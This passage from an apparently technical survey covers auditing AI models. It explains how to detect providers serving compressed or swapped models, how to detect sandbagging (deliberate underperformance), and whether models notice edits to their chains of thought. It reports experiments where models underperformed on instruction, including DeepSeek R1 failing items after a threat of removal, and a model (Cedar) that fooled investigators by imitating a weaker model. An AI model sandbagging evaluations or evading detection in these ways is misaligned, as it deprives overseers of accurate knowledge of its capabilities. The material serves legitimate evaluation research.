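| Yi-34B, 8-bit, Bitsandbytes | 74.89% | +0.05 | 2.51% | 3.20% |
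| Llama-2-7B, 4-bit, GPTQ | 47.21% | −0.58 | 8.26% | 12.53% |

The 8-bit GPTQ copy hardly changes any answers. It compresses only the weights, while the 8-bit Bitsandbytes copy also compresses the activations, the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. An auditor therefore can't predict how much the answers will change just from knowing that a copy is 8-bit.

Compression corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's top two options. For Llama-2-70B, the average gap was 0.758 on items it got right and 0.434 on items it got wrong, so a small disturbance more easily changes a wrong answer. Compressing the model to 4 bits with Bitsandbytes changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became correct, which nearly offset the right answers that were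 lost.

The figures for this 4-bit copy imply that, out of 14,079 items, about 453 answers went from right to wrong and 343 from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, gives a p-value of about 0.0001, while an unpaired comparison of the totals gives 0.18. But McNemar's test only detects a net gain or loss. It would miss the change in the 8-bit Yi-34B, whose answers switched between right and wrong on about 350 items with almost no net effect on the score.

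The auditor can instead count every changed answer and compare the total with the number expected from an honest provider. Suppose a genuine copy changes 1% of answers between runs and a compressed one changes 5%. An auditor who sends 110 items and flags the provider at four or more changes would wrongly accuse an honest provider 2.5% of the time and catch the compressed copy about 81% of the time.

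Those numbers depend on the honest rate, which the auditor has to measure. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the changes beyond those caused by a different inference engine, a restart or different batching of requests. Asking for letter-only answers helps keep this background variation low. When models reason before answering, the variation Hanna and Feng found between identical requests could hide most of the compression effects in the table.

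Choosing items with small margins would produce more changed answers per request. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), earlier work by Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit compression reduces confidence most on items where the original model was already unsure. Ordinary variation between runs probably changes more answers on these items too, so the auditor should measure the honest rate on the same items.

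Option probabilities carry more information than answer letters. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4-bit compression changed only 265 of 9,000 yes/no answers about images, where chance is 50%, but also shifted the scores behind answers that stayed the same. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) examined 802 altered copies of 19 open models on ordinary text. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original and altered models' token probabilities.

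Cai and colleagues rate probabilities as the strongest evidence available to a software audit, although differences in hardware and software also shift them slightly. Providers can withhold them, and in March 2025 four of the 11 in the survey by Cai and colleagues returned none.

### Ranking free-text responses

If a provider returns only text, the auditor can use ordinary requests instead of test items. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed the following method:

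1. Send the provider 100 prompts taken from real user conversations, once each.
2. Generate 100 responses to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Score every response by how surprising its tokens are to the trusted copy. The most probable token at each point has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks.
4. Find where the provider's response falls among the 100 trusted responses to the same prompt, as a fraction from 0 to 1.
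5. Check whether the 100 fractions are evenly spread.

If the provider serves the genuine model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere among the trusted ones, so the fractions should be spread evenly. A different model's fractions tend to cluster, for instance near 1 if its wording is often unlikely under the trusted copy. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the fractions depart from an even spread.

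Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by a compressed copy from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test that could not tell the models apart would average about 0.05. The table compares their test with an earlier one by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which compares the characters in the two sets of responses.

| Model | Rank test, 4-bit | Earlier test, 4-bit | Rank test, 8-bit | Earlier test, 8-bit |
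|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test detected 4-bit copies fairly often but did no better than chance on the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. With live providers, it flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% when the researchers ran the same model on another of their own graphics cards. The earlier test flagged Mistral at Hugging Face every time, but only because the interface dropped a leading space. With the space restored, it flagged the model 21% of the time.

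The prompts look like normal traffic, so a provider can't easily pick them out. However, the method needs a trusted copy of the model, so it doesn't work for models with private weights. Zhu and colleagues also did not test it against a provider that knew how it worked.

### Asking for random strings

Zhang and colleagues' method, IRIS, requires only text from the provider and a trusted source of the claimed model, which can itself be an API. It asks for short random strings, such as 16 random bits. Models are bad at randomness in characteristic ways, so a classifier can learn which strings are unusual for the claimed model. If unusual strings make up a share $a$ of the genuine model's responses, $q$ of the substitute's and $f$ of the provider's, the estimated share of swapped requests is

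$$\hat{\epsilon} = \frac{f-a}{q-a}.$$

With $a = 5\%$, $q = 65\%$ and $f = 23\%$, the estimate is 30%. The arithmetic resembles the correction for guessing, with $a$ in place of the chance level.

Zhang and colleagues simulated dishonest providers by mixing responses from 17 models, which gave 272 pairs of claimed model and substitute. When the substitute answered 30% of 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Those averages cover only the 218 pairs whose strings differed enough in a preliminary check. The 54 excluded pairs included close relatives within the Qwen3 and GPT-4 families, which a provider might plausibly swap to save money. IRIS reached a detection rate of at least 95% on only about half of the 272 pairs. When the substitute answered 10% of requests, the average detection rate on the 218 pairs fell to 30%.

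IRIS could also detect heavy compression. In tests on 4-bit copies of Qwen3 models, 35% of the 16-bit strings from the 0.6-billion-parameter copy looked unusual for the original model. That share rose to 74% at 1.7 billion parameters and 100% at 4 billion. The experiment did not include 8-bit copies.

Other text detectors have produced conflicting results on 8-bit copies. Cai and colleagues' classifiers could not tell the outputs of an 8-bit Llama-3-70B from the original's, with accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues separated the 8-bit and 16-bit responses of a 70-billion-parameter model almost perfectly in another dataset, but failed with an 8-billion-parameter model. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference.

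A detected difference doesn't prove that a provider cheated. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of real providers serving the same open model, including two that both advertised 8-bit copies of Mistral Nemo. The difference may have come from their software. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by counting a range of legitimate settings as honest. It kept false alarms at or below 6.9% on all 26 honest interfaces and, with 200 requests, detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It targets substitution with older releases, smaller models from the same family, and models from other families.

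IRIS's requests are also easy to recognise. A simple classifier flagged all 13 plainly worded requests for random strings and three of four disguised ones, so a provider could use the advertised model for flagged requests and a substitute for the rest.

### Which substitutions can a multiple-choice score expose?

With a few hundred private items, an auditor who knows the settings can detect a provider that always serves a much weaker model. Total accuracy is a poor test for compression or occasional swaps, and it can't reveal a different model with the same score. Comparing answers item by item can often reveal such a model, because two models with equal accuracy usually make different mistakes. It can also detect compression that changes many more answers than ordinary variation does, but it would probably miss the 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-2-70B, which changed 0.39% of answers.

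Some changes may not affect multiple-choice answers at all. For example, a provider could add a hidden instruction that weakens a model's refusals but leaves its knowledge intact. Zhu and colleagues' rank test detected such instructions at average rates of 0.86 to 0.90 across two models and three instructions.

With trusted hardware, customers wouldn't have to infer the model from its answers. A protected area of the processor can certify which weights and software are running. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output speed by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. But customers can't install the hardware themselves, so it only helps if the provider agrees to use it.

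## Can the pattern of answers reveal a model that fails on purpose?

Even if a tester knows exactly which model is running, the score may understate what the model can do, because the model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform on the test. Its developer may have prompted or trained it to hide an ability, or it may have read that a high score would count against it. Sandbagging matters most on benchmarks like WMDP, where a low score reassures testers.

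### A test for feigned impairment

Psychologists face a similar problem with people who may be faking an injury, and one of their tools is a forced-choice test. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes how the examinee must choose between a correct and an incorrect option, guessing if necessary. Someone with a genuine impairment scores about 50%, while someone who recognises the correct option and avoids it scores lower.

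A clinical review, *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, treats a score significantly below chance as the decisive sign of faking, and low scores that are still well above chance as much harder to interpret. Checking for below-chance scores also misses many fakers because, according to Orthey and colleagues, a substantial proportion deliberately answer at random and so score just as an impaired person would.

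### A worked example with 100 items

On 100 four-option items, the probability that a blind guesser gets at most $x$ right is

$$P(X \le x) = \sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.25^{\,i}\, 0.75^{\,100-i}.$$

A guesser averages 25 right answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3, and gets 17 or fewer right 3.8% of the time, 14 or fewer 0.5% of the time, and 10 or fewer about once in 7,000 tests. A tester who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore flag any score of 17 or lower.

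The more questions a sandbagging model can answer, the further its expected score falls below chance. Suppose it can answer a share $\kappa$ of the items, picks a distractor on those and guesses at random on the rest. With chance level $c$, its expected score is $(1-\kappa)c$. A model that can answer 50 of the 100 items averages 12.5 correct and scores 17 or lower, the range the test flags, 94% of the time. A model that can answer only 20 averages 20 correct and scores in that range 26% of the time.

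The threshold also depends on the answer key, because a model that always picks the letter that is least often correct can score below 25% on four-option questions without deliberately avoiding correct answers. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses that letter's share of the correct answers as the threshold. In the paper's four-option questions, the letter is D, which is correct 23.7% of the time.

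A model can score well below chance without using any knowledge of the subject. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology items, as an earlier section described. A model that avoided the longest option and picked at random among the other three would score about 18%. With 1,273 items, that is far below the 25% expected by chance. A tester should remove items with clues such as option length before reading a low score as a sign of hidden knowledge.

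### Small models told to underperform

In *Below-Chance Blindness* (April 2026), Cacioli tried the clinical test on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters). Each model answered 500 MMLU-Pro questions in each of four subjects: physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so chance accuracy was 10%. The models replied with a single letter and no reasoning. The main instruction was to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker models.

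Cacioli decided in advance to count the idea as plausible if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four subjects. Each of the last three columns is based on about a third as many items as the first two.

| Model | Normal | "Underperform" | Struggling student | Contrarian | Least likely option |
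|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45% | 43% | 44% | 38% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 26% | 39% | 16% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% | 39% | 44% | 34% | 5% |

Qwen and Phi mostly kept their usual answers when told to underperform, although both could evidently avoid correct answers. When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% in economics.

Llama scored lower when told to underperform, but its answers clustered on two letters, E (31.8%) and F (26.1%). Its normal answers were spread almost evenly, so this clustering is much stronger than ordinary position bias. On physics questions where the correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 points when it was told to underperform.

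### Do the answers follow the letter or the content?

That study kept every option in its published position, so the items themselves might have caused the bunching. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), ran the same models on the same 2,000 items and also rotated each item's options by one to nine places. Qwen and Phi again changed too little to analyse. Llama's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and it chose E on 51.2% of items. It chose E far less often in the first study, so the strength of the preference is uncertain.

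After the rotation, Llama chose E on 49.9% of items, although the content at every letter had changed. F's share went from 17.2% to 17.5% and G's from 12.1% to 12.8%. The total variation distance between the letter shares before and after the rotation was 0.025, compared with 0.481 between normal and sandbagging answers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, was 0.027 for the first comparison and 0.386 for the second.

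Cacioli's planned main test gave an ambiguous result. It compared Llama's answer to each item before and after rotation of the answer options. Llama kept the same letter on 37.3% of items, followed the content to its new letter on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%. The plan required Llama to keep the same letter on more than 50% of items.

That threshold was probably too strict. If Llama had ignored the content and picked letters at random, in the same proportions as its actual answers, it would have repeated its letter on only about 31% of items. It would also have followed the content on about 8%, less than half the actual figure. Accuracy by position also suggests that Llama chose partly by letter and partly by content. It was right on 72.1% of items with the answer at E and 4.3% of those with the answer at A. A model that chose purely by letter would have been right about half the time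 at E.

Gan and colleagues found a similar mixture in a model that they had trained to score lower. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on the answers of a smaller Qwen model and could vary the strength of the change. At a moderate setting, the fine-tuning raised the raw score for the letter D by 1.14 and changed the scores for the other letters by 0.4 or less. Answers changed mainly on items where the model's top two letters had been close in score. At the most extreme setting, 97% of the new errors were answers of D. Two Llama models trained in the same way favoured A instead.

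A tester needs only a log of the answers to look for such bunching. In tests by Gan and colleagues, no untampered model chose any one letter for more than 30% of its answers. But Cacioli warns that the false-alarm rate is unknown, because other kinds of pressure in a prompt might cause bunching too.

### Is it the model's strength or the wording?

DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model that reasons in writing, gave a very different result in a November 2025 experiment. It normally got about 95% of four-option MMLU marketing items right. When researchers told it that they were evaluating its abilities, that they would remove it if it performed too well, and that it therefore wanted to answer incorrectly, it got 5.8% right. Even with only 100 items, random guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a million tests.

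The chain of thought also revealed the sandbagging. On an item about the marketing environment, R1 identified "global" as the correct option, wrote that it had to answer wrongly, and looked for another option.

R1's strength is one possible explanation, but its instruction also differed from Cacioli's. R1 was told outright to give wrong answers, which is closer to "pick the least likely option" than to "underperform". Qwen and Phi fell below chance on average with that kind of wording, without any written reasoning, so a model doesn't need to be very strong to score below chance. Llama stayed above chance under every instruction, which suggests that some small models can't reliably avoid correct answers.

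Strong models don't always avoid the correct answer either. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to perform at a given percentage of their ability on 250 four-option questions.

| Requested share of ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
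| 20% | 1.2% | no result |

The sudden drop may come from answering each item separately. A model asked to score 60% should get any single item right more often than not, so it answers every item correctly, while a model asked to score 40% tends to answer every item wrongly. A score of 1.2% is three items out of 250, which no weak model would produce unless it was failing on purpose. Claude's 22.4% is too close to the 23.7% floor to show anything.

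A strong model was not caught by either test when the instruction was worded differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stayed at 97.6% on the same items when asked to imitate a weak model, but scored 32%, which is above chance, when told to answer as a beginner student. Its 250 answers as a beginner were also spread across the letters about as evenly as random choice would give (65 A, 73 B, 50 C and 62 D).

The wording of the instructions therefore seems to determine how a model tries to underperform, while its ability determines whether it can carry out that method. The evidence can't fully separate these effects, because R1 wrote out its reasoning and Cacioli's models did not. A cleaner test would give all the models the same items and instructions, with and without reasoning.

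### Adding noise to the weights

A tester who can alter the weights has another option. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that random damage should make an honest model worse but might break whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform. Their test has three steps:

1. Score the model as it is.
2. Add random noise to the weights at levels from zero up to the point where the model stops making sense, score it at each level, and repeat with five different sets of noise.
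3. Divide the best score by the original one to get the improvement ratio.

The tests, mostly on MMLU, ARC and WMDP, used models of roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters that were prompted to do badly. Noise raised the sandbagging models' scores significantly in all 17 pairs of model and benchmark (the results table lists 18). The ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.3, compared with 1.00 to 1.14 for the same models when they were not sandbagging.

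The method also worked on Mistral Large, which was not told to underperform but was shown a developer's note saying that the company would not deploy the model if it did too well at arithmetic. Its score on 30 free-response mathematics problems rose from 66.6% to 100% with the right noise.

However, the ratio can overstate how much hidden ability the noise has revealed. It uses the best score from hundreds of runs, so luck pushes it above 1 even for models that don't fail on purpose. And if a model avoids correct answers and scores 5% on four-option items, noise that reduces it to guessing will raise its score to 25%, a ratio of 5, without recovering any knowledge. Only a noised score clearly above chance shows a hidden ability, so testers should report the raw scores alongside the ratio.

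*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, partly replicated the result. It found ratios of about 2 for prompted models. But noise had little effect on two 70-billion-parameter models that the researchers had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where these models sandbagged and 1.038 where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. Tice and colleagues had found ratios of 3 and 5 for two smaller password-locked models, so the method's success may depend on how the training hid the ability.

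### Imitating a weaker model

All tests based on answers compare a suspected model's answers with those of an honest model that knows less. If a sandbagging model gives each possible set of answers with the same probability as an honest weaker model, these tests can't distinguish the two, because any rule that flags one will flag the other just as often.

Imitating a weaker model well is harder than matching its low score. When Gan and colleagues matched their fine-tuned Qwen to the overall accuracy of the smaller model it had learned from, it still answered D 46% of the time. It also got 41% of the hardest third of the items right, compared with 15% for the smaller model. A tester who knows how difficult the items are can look for such mismatches. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this with 196 requests from a safety benchmark that isn't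 multiple-choice. Its statistic flags models that fail easy items while passing hard ones. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught at least 80% of the models prompted to change their behaviour on only some items. A model that changes its behaviour on every item may still look consistent, so the researchers propose comparing it with its own earlier results.

Taylor and colleagues showed that a model that imitates a weaker one more closely can evade human investigators as well as statistical tests. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which two. One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, had learned to copy a weaker model's token probabilities as well as its chosen words. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one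 sandbagging model and classified all three honest models as sandbagging.

Training worked better than inspection. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that task. It also raised one honest model's score on GPQA Diamond by 10 points, so a gain doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging before they trust a low score. They caution that a model that underperforms for reasons of its own might resist the training, which could make it harder to restore than a password-locked model.

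## Can models tell that their own reasoning has been altered?

In November 2025, researchers had DeepSeek R1 fail marketing items on purpose and also tried to stop it by writing the first lines of its chain of thought. In the inserted text, the model reminded itself that it was honest and must always choose the correct answer. R1 kept sandbagging, and it reported more often that someone had altered its reasoning.

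In prefilling, researchers write part of a model's output and let the model continue from there. They use it to steer a model away from harmful plans and to find out which steps an answer depends on. Both uses could fail if the model notices the edit and changes its behavior in response.

A tester can check whether an edit changes the model's final answer and whether the model notices that the inserted text isn't its own. Suppose a model working on the item about the air we breathe has written that air is mostly nitrogen, and the tester inserts "But oxygen makes up a larger share." The model might correct the claim as if it were its own mistake and answer nitrogen, or it might point out that it didn't write the sentence and still answer oxygen.

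### Does the final answer survive?

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters:

1. They collected 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved.
2. They cut each model's own chain of thought 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through.
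3. At the cut, they made one of seven edits. Two were meant to be harmless (a step by another model, or a paraphrase of the reasoning so far) and two added noise (random characters, or a Wikipedia paragraph). The other three were misleading (a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the opening of reasoning about an unrelated topic).
4. They let the same model continue eight times and counted the answer as surviving if at least five of the eight continuations were right.

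In most conditions, the final answers nearly always stayed correct. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. The results depended most on which model continued the reasoning. After edits 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B reached a correct majority on 97% of problems even when the 1.5-billion-parameter model had written the opening. The small model did so on only 67% when it continued from QwQ-32B's opening.

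The majority rule is lenient, however. If each continuation is independently right 90% of the time, the model passes on 99.5% of problems, and at 80% it still passes on 94%. A model that guessed afresh each time would pass by luck on 3% of four-option items and 36% of two-option ones, and some of the logic problems have only two possible answers. The mathematics answers are numbers, so they have no fixed chance level. Since all nine models had solved every problem, we can also infer little from the results about problems that a model can only just solve.

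Paraphrasing, supposedly harmless, caused the most consistent loss of accuracy in mathematics. Von Recum and colleagues think this is because it removes expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning expressed doubt. After a paraphrase, the models continued in the more confident style, and the share was about 8%. The other edits raised it sharply. To test this explanation, they added "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. This raised survival by 20.5 points when unrelated reasoning had been inserted 10% of the way through, but by only about 3 points when the edit at that point was a paraphrase. The loss of doubt therefore seems to explain only part of the harm.

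Recovery also costs computation. A Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model.

Edits to a calculated result can be much more damaging. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models a problem together with an earlier chain of thought in which one digit of the result was wrong. On six word problems, the published rates imply that DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong digit every time, OpenAI's o1 about a third of the time and o3-mini never. Six problems are a very small sample. The altered reasoning was also in the user's message instead of the model's own output, so the models may have trusted it as they would other information from a user.

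### Does the model notice?

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking directly whether their reasoning had been altered. They used the 198 items of GPQA Diamond, 200 random items from MMLU-Pro, and the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with numerical answers.

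For the yes-or-no tests, the researchers altered a random half of the chains of thought. They told the model that someone might or might not have changed its reasoning, and asked which was the case. Chance accuracy is therefore 50%, however many answer options the benchmark item has. In some runs, the model judged a finished chain of thought. In others, it received only the first half, continued the reasoning, and had to point out any changes as it went.

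In separate tests, the researchers altered every chain of thought, told the model what kind of edit they had made, and asked it to locate the edit. The table combines the two kinds of test, and its results for locating an edit are from the 200 MMLU-Pro items.

| Edit | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one irrelevant sentence | Altered or not? | Above 50%, generally the best result |
| Delete the second half | Altered or not? | Mostly close to 50% on GPQA and MMLU-Pro |
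| Replace with another model's reasoning | Altered or not? | Mostly close to 50% |
| Paraphrase all the reasoning shown | Altered or not? | Close to 50%, sometimes below |
| Insert one irrelevant sentence | Where? | 42.5% (GPT-OSS) to 89.5% (Qwen) |
| Delete one step | Where? | Low single digits |
| Paraphrase one step | Where? | Low single digits |

A model that guesses on 200 yes-or-no trials will usually score between 43% and 57%, by the interval formula from the section on guessing. On the 30 AIME problems, the range is 32% to 68%, so the somewhat higher scores there are weaker evidence of detection than they appear. The yes-or-no tests cover 72 combinations of model, item set, edit and timing. Even if no model could detect anything, three or four of these would differ from 50% at the usual significance threshold.

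Napa and colleagues also gave each model another model's reasoning, with and without an edit. On MMLU-Pro, no model was significantly better at detecting changes to its own reasoning than to another model's, and GPT-OSS and Kimi scored slightly higher on other models' reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models recognise odd reasoning in general and have no special knowledge of their own. The comparison could have missed a modest advantage, because with 200 items in each condition, a difference must be about 10 points to be significant.

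In two successful detections, the models noticed errors specific to the multiple-choice format. Kimi noticed that its reasoning went through the options from A to I but skipped H. Qwen noticed that a replacement chain of thought attached the wrong letters to three options of a GPQA item. The wrong letters may be an artifact of the test, if the model that wrote the replacement saw the options in a different order.

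The irrelevant sentence was also unusually easy to spot, because it was always the same statement about the Amazon rainforest. When the researchers replaced it with a sentence that concerned the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell well below 50%. Missed alterations can't explain this by themselves, because a model that always answered "no" would still be right on the unaltered half. Either the models flagged more unaltered chains than altered ones, or the scoring program counted missing verdicts as wrong.

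### "I'm a pirate!"

Before their November 2025 work, the researchers ran similar, informal tests on DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using free-response mathematics problems. They told each model that they would alter its thoughts in half of the trials. They removed the second half of each chain of thought, where the model usually reaches its answer, then edited the rest and let the model finish. Even after large edits, such as removing many words, the models reported a change in fewer than half of the trials.

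In one test, the researchers replaced a sentence in the model's reasoning with "I'm a pirate!" In 42.2% of cases, R1 reported that its reasoning had changed, compared with 1.4% for GPT-OSS. The researchers had trouble getting GPT-OSS to accept that a user could edit its reasoning, so its low rate may partly reflect a misunderstanding of the question.

They also asked the models to name the most suspicious sentence, whether or not they thought there had been a change. R1 picked the pirate sentence in 56.8% of cases, so in at least 14.6% of cases it identified the right sentence but didn't report a change. When the researchers paraphrased a sentence instead, both models identified it about as often as random guessing would.

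R1 detected some edits because they contradicted its instructions. The researchers told it to act as a harmful medical assistant and then inserted a thought about giving ethical advice. R1 flagged the thought as foreign in 38% of cases, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2% when there was no edit. The edit had little effect on its behavior, since 92% of its final answers were still harmful.

### What accuracy leaves out

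Let $H$ be the share of altered chains that a model calls altered (its hits), and $F$ the share of unaltered chains that it calls altered (its false alarms). If half the chains are altered, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H-F}{2}.$$

Very different models can therefore have the same accuracy, as these invented cases show.

| How the model answers | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
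| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| "Yes" only when very sure | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| "Yes" at the slightest doubt | 90% | 70% | 60% |

A researcher who wants to edit reasoning without being noticed needs to know which case applies. The third model would let most edits pass, while the fourth would object to nearly all of them and to most unedited reasoning. Napa and colleagues plot only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish these cases. But when they didn't warn the models about possible changes, the models didn't comment when half the reasoning was missing or when it had been replaced, so their 50% accuracy was equivalent to always answering "no".

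The false-alarm rate can also change with the task, so a rate measured on one task can't be carried over to another. On ordinary marketing items, R1 reported a change in 0.1% of unaltered chains. When the researchers told R1 to answer incorrectly, the rate rose to 20%, often because R1 confused which answer it was supposed to give.

A model can appear to detect an edit when the edit has only made it more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Detecting the Disturbance*. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed a sentence, they added a vector representing a concept to its internal activations, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", its accuracy reached 97.3%, against a chance level of 50%. But when they made the same injections before questions such as whether humans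 can breathe underwater without equipment, the answers shifted towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount, with a correlation of 0.999 between the two shifts.

Asking for the injection's location avoids this problem, because a push towards "yes" doesn't favor any one sentence. Llama identified which of ten sentences contained the injection with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when the injection was in the model's early layers.

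The chance of locating an edit by guessing depends on the length of the chain of thought. In a chain of 50 sentences, a random pick is right 2% of the time, so the low single-digit scores for deletions and paraphrases may be no better than guessing. The 42.5% for GPT-OSS is lower than a yes-or-no score of 60% but much further above chance. The baseline can also depend on how the researchers chose which step to edit. For paraphrases, Napa and colleagues asked in their prompt for a step about halfway through, so a model that always named a middle step could do better than a random pick.

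A deletion can be hard to notice when the answer remains in the reasoning. If a model settles on B in the first half of a chain and spends the rest checking it, deleting the second half may leave text that looks finished. If the model still answers B, that is weak evidence of robustness, because it can just copy the letter. Such copying may be one reason late edits did little damage in von Recum and colleagues' tests. Testers could cut every chain before the first mention of the correct option, or report separately on the cases where it remains.

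### A test that asks no question

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) edits a model's answer while the model is writing it. Whenever the model writes "the", a program replaces it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model has to continue from there. Nobody warns the model or asks whether it noticed. Each of 19 open models, with about 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered 100 factual questions with each of 101 replacement words or phrases, for a total of 10,100 trials. Three language models then labelled the replies by majority vote.

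Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies said that a word was out of place, 12% to 48% still gave the correct answer, and 62% to 97% became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. A reply could have more than one of these labels. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been substituted, and the rate did not exceed 1.3% for any model.

Models that did comment on the odd word usually gave an innocent explanation, calling it a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. Von Recum and colleagues saw something similar when they inserted unrelated reasoning, and one model wrote that it had gone "a bit off track". In both tests, the models noticed that something was wrong but didn't conclude that someone else had altered their reasoning. An innocent explanation is reasonable for a model that hasn't been told about tampering, since typos are far more common in ordinary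 text than secret edits.

The test also makes substitution hard for models to report, because the program keeps replacing words in their comments. When it changed "the" to "lantern", Qwen2.5-32B's comment read "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The rate of under 0.1% therefore doesn't show how often models would identify a single edit. The three judges labelled only edited replies, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 1% to 46%.

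Cetoli also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each word it wrote. Surprisal rose after the substitutions in all 19 models. He takes this as a sign that every model registers the edit internally, but it doesn't show that a model can tell its own words from inserted ones, because odd text makes the next words harder to predict whoever wrote it. The size of the rise also didn't match how often models commented on the odd word. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest rise and remarked on it in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a much smaller rise and remarked on it in 46%.

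### Noticing, or willingness to report?

A model's yes-or-no answer depends on how much evidence of an edit it has and on its threshold, the amount of evidence at which it answers "yes". Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, separates the two. Suppose the evidence follows a bell curve across chains of thought, and an edit raises it by one standard deviation. A model whose threshold is halfway between the averages for altered and unaltered chains correctly flags 69% of altered chains and wrongly flags 31% of unaltered ones, so its accuracy is 69%. If its threshold is two standard deviations above the average for unaltered chains, it flags 16% of altered chains and 2% of unaltered ones. Its accuracy then falls to 57%, about the top of the range expected from guessing on 200 trials, even though the evidence is the same.

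A model that can sometimes notice edits can still score near 50% if it is reluctant to report them. Several results suggest that this reluctance does lower scores. R1 picked out the pirate sentence more often than it reported a change. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how models detect concepts injected into their activations, and found that they answer "no" by default unless evidence of an injection suppresses that response. Detection improved substantially when the researchers removed the internal directions associated with refusals.

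Detection also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept the questions on which a model always gave the same preference, wrote the start of its reasoning in favor of the other option, and later asked whether any of the text had been inserted. On 651 such questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rate and its correct-rejection rate) of 67.6%, where guessing gives 50%. It had no false alarms, so it detected about 35% of the insertions. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, this rose to 95%. Warning models in advance increased both detection and false alarms.

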